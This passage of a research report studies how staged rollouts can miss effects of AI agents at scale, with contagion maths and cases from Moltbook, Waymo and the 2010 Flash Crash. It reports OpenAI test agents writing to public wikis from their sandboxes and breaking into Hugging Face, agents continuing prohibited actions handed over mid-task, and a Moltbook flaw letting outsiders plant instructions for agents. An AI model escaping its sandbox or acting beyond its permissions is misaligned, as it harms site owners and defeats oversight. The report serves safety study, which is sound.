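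Their method records the average outcome, its spread and the treated share in every period. It then fits a rule that predicts the next period's average and spread from the current ones. It applies that rule repeatedly from the start, once as if everyone had been treated and once as if no one had, and takes the difference between the two results. In simulations where the true effect was known, it did better than the polynomial method, including in a case where the influence of treated neighbours first rose and then fell as their number grew.

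*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the method on two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. The data provider is confidential, but the setting resembled a ride-hailing service, where drivers compete for the same passengers. A standard analysis that ignored interference gave misleading conclusions. The new method reversed them without any data on which participants interacted. Its estimates had the same direction as those from a method that did use such data on all three measures. The two methods also agreed on statistical significance for the main measure.

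This is encouraging, since a company that runs one of many competing agents won't know the whole network. But the comparison shows only that two methods agreed, since nobody observed the true total effect. Shirani and Bayati also developed the method they were testing. And a rule fitted to periods in which at most 10 per cent of people had agents must still be extrapolated to 100 per cent. Taking more readings over time can show how effects spread at the shares tested, but it would miss a change that begins at 25 per cent.

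### Behaviour that starts above a threshold

Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that their low-degree models generally exclude thresholds, where nothing happens until enough of a person's contacts have the treatment, and saturation, where treating more contacts makes no further difference. Behaviour that spreads from agent to agent produces a threshold for the whole population.

Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) defines it as the average number of new cases that one infectious individual causes in an otherwise fully susceptible population. An epidemic can grow only if this number is above 1. For AI agents, a "case" could be an agent that picks up a false belief about a seller or a habit of retrying refused requests.

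Suppose a behaviour has a reproduction number of 4 at full deployment, and agents' owners mix at random with everyone else. If only a share *p* of people have agents, the reproduction number falls to 4*p*, because only that share of an owner's contacts have an agent that could pick up the behaviour. The behaviour can keep spreading only if this number exceeds 1, which requires *p* to be above 25 per cent. This threshold differs from critical mass, which is the share of agents that must already hold a behaviour before it spreads. Once *p* is above 25 per cent, a single affected agent can start the spread.

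When the reproduction number *R* is below 1, one affected agent leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total, counting itself. When *R* is above 1, an outbreak that does not die out early eventually reaches a share *z* of the agents, where *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), if each agent adopts the behaviour at most once.

| Share of people with agents | Reproduction number | Result of one affected agent |
|---|---|---|
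| 5% | 0.2 | 1.25 cases on average |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.7 cases on average |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5 cases on average |
| 40% | 1.6 | 64% of agents, if the outbreak takes hold |
| 100% | 4 | 98% of agents, if the outbreak takes hold |

In a population of millions, the proportion of agents affected would be close to zero at 5, 10 and 20 per cent deployment. Any polynomial fitted to those measurements would predict almost no effect at full deployment. Even the forecast for 40 per cent would fail, though operators would then discover the problem with 40 per cent of people exposed rather than everyone.

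Researchers could predict from a partial rollout that a behaviour will spread widely at full deployment if they traced how it passes between agents instead of counting how many agents have it. An average of 1.7 cases per outbreak implies a reproduction number of about 0.4. If that number applies at a 10 per cent share and grows in proportion to the share, it would reach about 4 at full deployment, above the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. The estimate requires logs that show which agent passed the behaviour to which, and enough small outbreaks to average over.

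It also requires each agent to keep responding to a contact in the same way as the number of agents around it grows. Baumann and Starnini's experiments on sharing political posts give reason to doubt that, because their agents' responses changed with the number of contacts they had. The results also contained a jump that a smooth curve would not capture. On a sparse network, the post about gun rights went from a small following to about 73 per cent of agents once roughly 1.6 per cent of them had shared it at the start, while the other three posts grew gradually. Everyone in these networks was an agent, so the experiments varied the number of initial sharers, not the share of people with agents. With only 1,000 agents, the jumps were also less sharp than theory predicts for a very large population, so a small trial could make an abrupt change look gradual.

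A similar threshold appears when agents create other agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) gives a synthetic example in which each agent with authority to act creates several candidates in a sandbox, and the system promotes some of them to act as well. If an agent creates three candidates on average, the family tree is certain to die out if the system promotes fewer than a third of them. If each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree is 1.23 per cent when each agent has 0.6 promoted offspring on average, 9.68 per cent when it has 1, and 51.86 per cent when it has 1.4.

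Above the threshold, making individual agents safer hardly helps. Cutting each agent's chance of harm from 0.5 to 0.001 per cent only lowers the last figure to 51.10 per cent, because a tree that grows without end will eventually contain a harmful agent. In a rollout that stayed below the threshold, the same improvement would look like a success.

### Has anyone measured a reproduction number for agents?

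*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI agents. It proposes that unsafe strategies spread through agent populations as diseases do, and it defines a reproduction number for them but doesn't measure it. In the simplest case, this is the number of agents an affected agent hands its work to before it recovers or someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe strategy.

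Their experiments bear on the second factor. Agents from four model set-ups carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them unfinished work that was already heading towards such an action. But the researchers used a modified model to write the unfinished work, and tested only one handover at a time. Wu and colleagues say that such a test can't measure the reproduction number, and that measuring contact and recovery rates requires experiments on whole groups of agents with detailed monitoring.

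Simulations have produced some estimates. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a reproduction number for harmful content that agents pass on through shared material, and finds that a few agents did most of the spreading. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, studied how alarm spread among 24 simulated people, each run by a language model, as they left a building. The fitted reproduction number was above 1 in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 1.4. Alarm did not spread disproportionately more easily as more people became alarmed, so there was no sign of a critical mass.

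A staged rollout can miss a behaviour whose reproduction number is only slightly above 1. If that number were 1.4 at full deployment and agents mixed randomly, the behaviour could spread widely only once more than 1/1.4, or 71 per cent, of the population had agents. Operators could therefore give agents to two-thirds of the population without seeing a large outbreak. Durupinar's value comes from a small crowd in one building, so it isn't a forecast for agents that shop or write software. The share of the crowd that was alarmed late in the simulation also ranged from zero to 76 per cent, and the results depended on which language model ran the agents.

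### Filling whole towns, firms or markets

Operators can restore contact between agents by giving them to nearly everyone in a few clusters, which are groups whose members deal mostly with one another. A cluster might be a town, a firm or the market for one kind of product.

Suppose the example market consists of 20 equal towns, and 90 per cent of each person's deals are with people in the same town. Giving agents to everyone in one town uses the same number of agents as a random 5 per cent rollout, but it puts agents on both sides of 4.5 per cent of all deals instead of 0.25 per cent. The town has 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 8 = 20.6 failures per 100 deals, while the other towns stay close to 10. The difference of 10.6 is a little below the total effect of 12, whereas the random rollout seemed to show an improvement. A behaviour with a reproduction number of 4 at full deployment would have a reproduction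 number of about 3.6 in this town, so it could spread there and the operators would see it.

The remaining error comes from deals that cross the town's boundary. If 40 per cent of deals crossed it, the town would have only 16.4 failures per 100. Agents could make this problem worse, because they can search distant sellers as easily as local ones. The rollout itself may therefore open up a town that was previously a fairly closed market. Clustering by product market might then work better than clustering by place, though sellers who trade in several markets would still connect the clusters.

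Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025), in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, combine clusters with extrapolation. The operators first choose some clusters, then run a staggered rollout only inside them. With enough agents for 10 per cent of the population, they could choose a fifth of the towns and supply agents to a quarter and then half of the people there. Because the readings inside those towns are at 0, 25 and 50 per cent, the forecast weights them by 3, −8 and 6 instead of 171, −360 and 190.

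The researchers tested the design on a real network of products that Amazon customers buy together, with simulated outcomes that depended on groups of up to three products. They treated 10 per cent of the products in each case.

| Products eligible for treatment | Share of them treated at the end | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 10% | 38 |
| A random selection | About 50% | 0.32 |
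| Clusters with shared features | About 50% | 0.22 |
| Clusters based on the full network | 100% | 0.024 |

Most of the improvement came from treating a larger share of fewer products, even when the researchers chose the products at random. That result wouldn't carry over to every market. In the example market, a random fifth of the population would still deal mostly with people outside that fifth, so the method would count only a fifth of the effect of agent-to-agent deals and estimate a total effect of −0.8 instead of 12. Choosing 4 of the 20 towns would give an estimate of about 10.7. The two-stage design also had no clear advantage over an ordinary staggered rollout when Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on at most two products.

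The clusters that best contain interference may also differ most from one another. Clusters based on the full Amazon network cut 7,670 links between products, compared with 41,243 for clusters based on shared features, but the average treatment effects of the network-based clusters varied about six times as much. A remote town keeps most of its trade local partly because it is unusual, and its residents may use agents differently from people in a large city.

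Differences between towns also limit precision. If failure rates normally vary between towns with a standard deviation of 3 per 100 deals, a comparison of four towns with agents and four without has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5 per 100, however many deals each town contains. Such a comparison could detect an increase of 12 per 100 but not one of 3. Comparing each town with its own past would narrow the margin if the differences between towns are stable over time.

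Clusters reproduce the density of agents under full deployment but not their total number. If everyone in a town of 50,000 has an agent, the town has 50,000 agents, while a country may have tens of millions. The town's agents put little load on a national bank or delivery service, and a company that sells nationwide has little reason to redesign its business for them. Where the outcome depends on the size of the population, as it did in the simulated market of Zhang and colleagues, even a whole town may be too small to predict the effects of full deployment.

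### Switching a whole market on and off

Operators can reproduce both the density and the total number of agents in full deployment by repeatedly giving everyone agents for a while and then withdrawing them. They compare the same market in periods with and without agents, so there are no deals between treated and untreated people, and national services carry the full load while agents are deployed. If operators choose the periods with agents at random, a holiday or a change in the weather is no more likely to fall in one kind of period than the other.

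The main difficulty is carryover, Bayati and colleagues' term for effects that last beyond the period that caused them. Prices that rose while agents were active may take days to fall, and agents may return with memories of earlier deals.

Suppose that after each switch, the failure rate in the example market moves half the remaining distance to its new level every day. If agents were present every other day, the rate would settle into a cycle, rising to 18 failures per 100 deals by the end of each day with agents and falling only to 14 by the end of each day without them. The measured difference would be 4 failures per 100 deals, a third of the total effect.

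With seven-day periods, the difference at the end of each period would be 11.8. But four weeks would then contain only four periods instead of 28, so chance differences between weeks would matter more. Operators can ignore the first few days after each switch, which removes much of the carryover but leaves less data to analyze.

Measuring contagion may require even longer periods. If a behaviour has a reproduction number of 4 and each round of spread takes a day, one affected agent leads to four new cases on the first day and about a million on the tenth. A two-week test would detect an outbreak that a one-day test would miss. But agents that remember the behaviour could bring it back in the next "on" period, in which case the periods would no longer be independent.

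Some effects can't be switched off. Cortez and colleagues note that people can't be untreated after a medicine has had lasting effects or an advertisement has reached them. Similarly, if agents reveal a firm's lowest price, removing them doesn't undo the effect on the market. Businesses may also behave differently in a test they know will end next week. A supplier won't dismiss its clerks or rebuild its ordering system for agents that come and go. The design therefore suits fast effects, such as load and response times, better than slow ones, such as investment and employment.

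Switching also exposes the whole market from the first "on" period, which gives up the main protection of a staged deployment. Operators could limit the harm by switching only a few towns on and off in random order, but some deals would again cross town boundaries, and the number of agents would again be small.

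## Which effects appeared only in the field?

Most effects first noticed in the field came from something earlier tests had left out. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people ran fleets of agents or posed as agents themselves. Test agents at OpenAI found a public wiki they could edit from inside their sandboxes. A power cut stalled self-driving taxis across San Francisco. In the market crash of May 2010, the trading programs of competing firms reacted to one another. Developers could have tested for most of these effects beforehand, although a partial rollout would often have missed them.

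### Moltbook: a large population without stages

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, while people are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act from its owner's computer.

Moltbook did not launch in stages and at first did not limit registrations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports 44 posts on 28 January and about 7,400 on 30 January. By 5 February, Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents, according to Fortune (2026).

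Moltbook's security failed within days. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, describes how its researchers, browsing as ordinary visitors, found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change the entire database. The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. An outsider could take over any agent, or edit a post to plant instructions that thousands of other agents would read. Wiz reported the flaw on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later. According to the database, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

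Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders. It did not disclose the price, according to the Associated Press's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

Far fewer agents took part than registered. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. Only 184,909 agents had posted or commented, about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million registered. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90 per cent.

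### Did the agents behave like people online?

Activity on Moltbook resembled activity on human platforms in some overall statistics. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted most of the discussion, and that new comments tailed off with a post's age much as they do on Twitter. But upvotes rose less with the number of comments than they do on Reddit. A Reddit discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. The researchers tested four explanations for this difference, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, and ruled out all four.

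Some patterns held only around the launch. At first, the number of comments per post followed a power law, in which very large discussions are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Over eight months, a curve with fewer very large discussions fitted better. Researchers who stopped collecting data in February could have mistaken a launch effect for a lasting one.

Studies of who answered whom found little conversation. In Holtz's data on 6,159 agents from the first three and a half days, 93.5 per cent of comments got no reply, and 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts over 40 days and reports that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads.

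Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run in both directions, differ widely. Holtz reports 19.7 per cent, Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3 per cent, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1 per cent among 15,083 accounts. Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on a post, and could retrieve at most 100 per post, whereas Holtz also counted replies to comments. The studies also cover different days. All three figures are below the 22 to 70 per cent that the first two studies cite for human networks.

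The shape of the network was also unusual. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compared a network of 17,417 agents with several human networks. It had about as many links as expected for a human network of that size, but the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all interactions, and well-connected agents dealt mostly with poorly connected ones. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found a core of 0.9 per cent of 39,924 users. Removing random users did little damage to the network, but removing the most connected ones broke it up.

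That fragility may partly reflect spam. One account in the Sodano data wrote 120,969 comments, about 8 per cent of the total, while the median user wrote one. De Marzo and colleagues excluded the 0.8 per cent of posts that spam bots had flooded, which removed about half of all stored comments. A network connected mainly by such accounts would fragment without them, whether its members were AI agents or people.

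De Marzo and colleagues also warn that misinformation could spread through the network's hubs without having to pass any contagion threshold. Their warning follows from a theory about idealised networks. Nobody traced a falsehood across Moltbook, and agents that rarely reply to one another may pass on very little.

### How much did people steer?

Agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion, claim consciousness and declare hostility to humans. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people prompted most of these episodes. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so Li expected regular posts from agents acting alone and irregular posts from agents prompted by people. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

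Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3 per cent as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with irregular posters, one came from the platform's own design, and one had mixed origins.

However, an agent can post irregularly without any help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The average gap is then 1/*p* wakings, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient is

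√(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts at one in five wakings scores 0.89 and counts as unclear. It has to post at more than three in four to count as autonomous. The site was offline for about 44 hours after the security failure. If the calculation included this shutdown, an agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.44 and count as human-influenced.

The timing method can also err in the other direction, because a person can tell an agent to advertise a cryptocurrency every time it wakes. Li compared the timing with post content and owner profiles and found no association with either. Better support comes from the restart, when 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular posters, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so an early return mainly shows that the owner was paying attention.

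The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the case against the viral stories is stronger because it depends on only a few accounts having had human help. De Marzo and colleagues consider it implausible that humans directly controlled most interactions, because there were so many. Both claims can be true if people staged the viral posts while most interactions took place without direct human control.

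### One checklist for every agent

Much of the behaviour of OpenClaw agents on Moltbook had a simpler source, a checklist that they regularly downloaded from the site and followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of this and two related instruction files. Until about 1 March, the checklist didn't tell agents to read replies to their own posts, which probably explains why so few authors returned to them. Every example post in the files used the community "general", and 63.4 per cent of posts went there.

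A change to the checklist reached the whole population within hours, with no staged rollout. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits from several hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent, because posts multiplied faster than comments.

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat six such changes as natural experiments and conclude that firm limits work while gentle advice does not. Some of their figures make this less certain. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions fell by 88 per cent, from 32.9 to 4.0. Almost the entire fall was in comments, and the limit of 20 could explain it if a few newcomers had previously written thousands each. But new agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the limit of 3, so either the site did not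 fully enforce the limit or the first day was measured differently in the study and on the site.

A filter on cryptocurrency promotion followed on 14 February. Promotional posts about cryptocurrency in "general" fell by 83 per cent, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Had the share stayed the same, there would still have been only about 4,730 such posts a day, so roughly 97 per cent of the fall came from the drop in overall posting there. The share fell to 15.1 per cent later in the month, then rose to 53.1 per cent after 25 February, when the site both introduced a test for new posts and relaxed its rules on following other agents.

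Field data of this kind cannot establish what caused an effect, because each change reached every agent at once. There was no similar group without the change to compare against, and nobody could return Moltbook to its earlier state and rerun it. More posts would not help, because they would still come from one population, which counts as a single run.

### Test agents on a public wiki

A smaller case supports a stronger explanation because its record shows what the agents could see. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, OpenAI's test agents discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) covers 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits. The agents had to answer a series of timed questions about public statistics. Agents that were further along wrote down questions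 and answers, which helped others with the same task. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and none remembered anything after its run.

The agents largely copied what they saw. Newcomers chose a page about a fifth of the time when it accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits. When the usual wording on a page differed from the recent wording elsewhere, agents followed the page's wording in 72 per cent of 348 cases.

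A very simple model reproduced how agents gathered on pages. Each newcomer opens a new page with probability 0.26, and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. The model has 2.8 per cent of pages attracting at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 per cent in the recorded data. It does not include friendship, reputation or interest in any subject. Concentrated attention on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that its agents formed a human-like society.

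Copying also makes such a population easy to steer, since an early writer can set the convention for those who follow. But agents with the same task tended to arrive at the same time, and the shared task could lead them to similar usernames without any copying. Terms coined on the wiki are better evidence of copying. When a page used only "#4" for the fourth question, newcomers wrote "R4" just 5 per cent of the time. A sandbox could easily settle whether the agents copy by assigning one of the two forms to each page at random.

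### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets, some in the middle of intersections, and that the company suspended its service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that mobile networks failed along with the traffic lights.

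Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the delays. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road. Waymo is the only source for the 7,000 figure, which Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) repeats.

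According to IoT Insider, Waymo said the outage had exposed limits in procedures from its early deployment. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Waymo then updated the whole fleet to account for regional power cuts.

Ordinary growth can hide this weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 cars has a 1 per cent chance of needing help in any minute, independently of the others. The average is 10 requests a minute, and staff who can answer 20 a minute will fall short in only about 2 minutes out of 1,000. As the fleet grows, random peaks become smaller relative to the average, so the service seems easier to run at each stage. But if a power cut raises the chance to 20 per cent for every car, about 200 requests arrive in a minute, and the staff need about ten minutes to clear them even if no more come in. A service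 can therefore pass every stage and still fail when one event affects all its agents.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

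1. At 2:32 p.m., in a falling market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the early contracts and then sold them on.
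3. With few other buyers left, these firms traded with one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover.
5. Meanwhile, many automated traders had withdrawn from individual shares. Some trades went through at a cent or at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

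The selling program treated higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would aim to sell about 9,000 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would aim to sell about 18,000, even though no new buyers had appeared.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on this program, replying that the fund had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen point instead to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the futures price in line with the price of a fund tracking the same index.

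In 2015, American prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' explanation fitted the data.

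In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found that high-frequency trading firms kept to their usual trading pattern when prices fell. A test of each program's normal behaviour would therefore have given little warning. Even with detailed trading records, researchers still disagree about how much each factor mattered, because the crash happened only once.

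### Which test could have shown each effect?

The answers below are judgements, because nobody has run these tests on the same systems as they were before the effects appeared. A stress test subjects a system to deliberate overload, failure or attack.

| Effect | Single-agent test | Small sandbox | Stress test | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook: outsiders could control any agent | No | No | Yes, with an attack on the site | Only if someone attacked early |
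| Moltbook: people ran fleets and posed as agents | No | No | Partly, with hired testers | Yes, if strangers could join |
| Moltbook: agents rarely conversed | Partly, by following the checklist | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Wiki: test agents shared answers | Only the way out of the sandbox | Yes, with a page they could edit | Yes, with many runs at once | Perhaps |
| Waymo: help requests arrived together | No | Yes, with a simulated help desk | Yes | Only if power failed during a stage |
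| Flash Crash: programs reacted to one another | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, with several firms' programs | Unlikely |

Staged release works less well here than its reputation suggests, because it reveals only what happens during the stage. If a city has a power cut of this size once in ten years, a three-month stage has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. A developer can simulate one in an afternoon by sending the help desk 200 requests at once.

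Most of these effects were foreseeable. Waymo had already programmed its cars to handle dark traffic signals, so the remaining question was how many would ask for help at once. Moltbook's flaw, a database key with too much access, is a familiar mistake, and Wiz found it within minutes. Moltbook's founder has said that he wrote none of the site's code and left the work to AI.

Testers can sometimes foresee the general kind of event but not the exact one. Nobody would have guessed that test agents would gather on small German wikis, but a tester could have foreseen the general problem by asking whether an agent in the sandbox could write to any outside site. The Flash Crash of 2010 would have been harder to study in a sandbox. People had already blamed automated selling for the crash of October 1987, but to reproduce the 2010 crash, a tester would have needed rival firms' programs and a realistic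 shortage of buyers.

The slow growth of upvotes on Moltbook is the best candidate for a surprise. It did no known harm, and it still has no accepted explanation, so nobody could have designed a test for it in advance.

### What is still possible after full release

Operators can still limit growth. If Moltbook had allowed each owner five agents, its 17,000 owners could have registered at most 85,000. It could also have let the population double at most once a week, so that growing from 1,000 to 1.5 million agents would have taken about eleven weeks. Either limit needs a reliable way to identify owners. The February caps applied to each new agent, so a person with a script could avoid them by registering more agents.

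A company can also keep some randomly chosen towns or groups of customers without agents, as a long-term comparison group. The comparison weakens if people in that group obtain agents elsewhere. If 30 per cent of them do, and those agents work equally well, the measured effect is only about 70 per cent of the real one. Interference also remains, because the group still deals with agents from outside. But the group retains people who can do the work by hand, which would make a later rollback easier.

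Moltbook could have tested updates the same way, by sending each new checklist to a random half of its agents first. Comparing the two halves would have shown fairly well whether a new step made authors return to their own posts. The comparison would have been a less reliable measure of the step's effect on the total volume of discussion, because both halves posted in the same threads.

Shared incident records would help others recognise a problem sooner. The wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' pages in June, and agents from the same OpenAI infrastructure broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. The public learned of the wiki only on 4 September, when four independent researchers published its history. A shared record might have connected these events earlier if both website owners and AI companies could report to it. The record should also count both successes and failures.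 For example, calculating a failure rate from Waymo's 7,000 crossings requires knowing how many cars stalled.

Finally, operators can monitor the load on shared resources to detect when many agents react to the same event. In the taxi example, independent requests average 10 a minute with a variance of about 10. If a minor disturbance produces 200 requests in one minute out of 100, the average rises only to 11.9, but the variance rises to about 370. A variance far above the average therefore suggests that requests have a common cause, and operators can detect this from small disturbances before a large one arrives.

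Each company sees only its own agents' requests, so the owner of the shared resource often has the best view of the total. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, that owner was the exchange. Its safeguard only had to detect that the next trades would move the price too far, without identifying who was selling or why.
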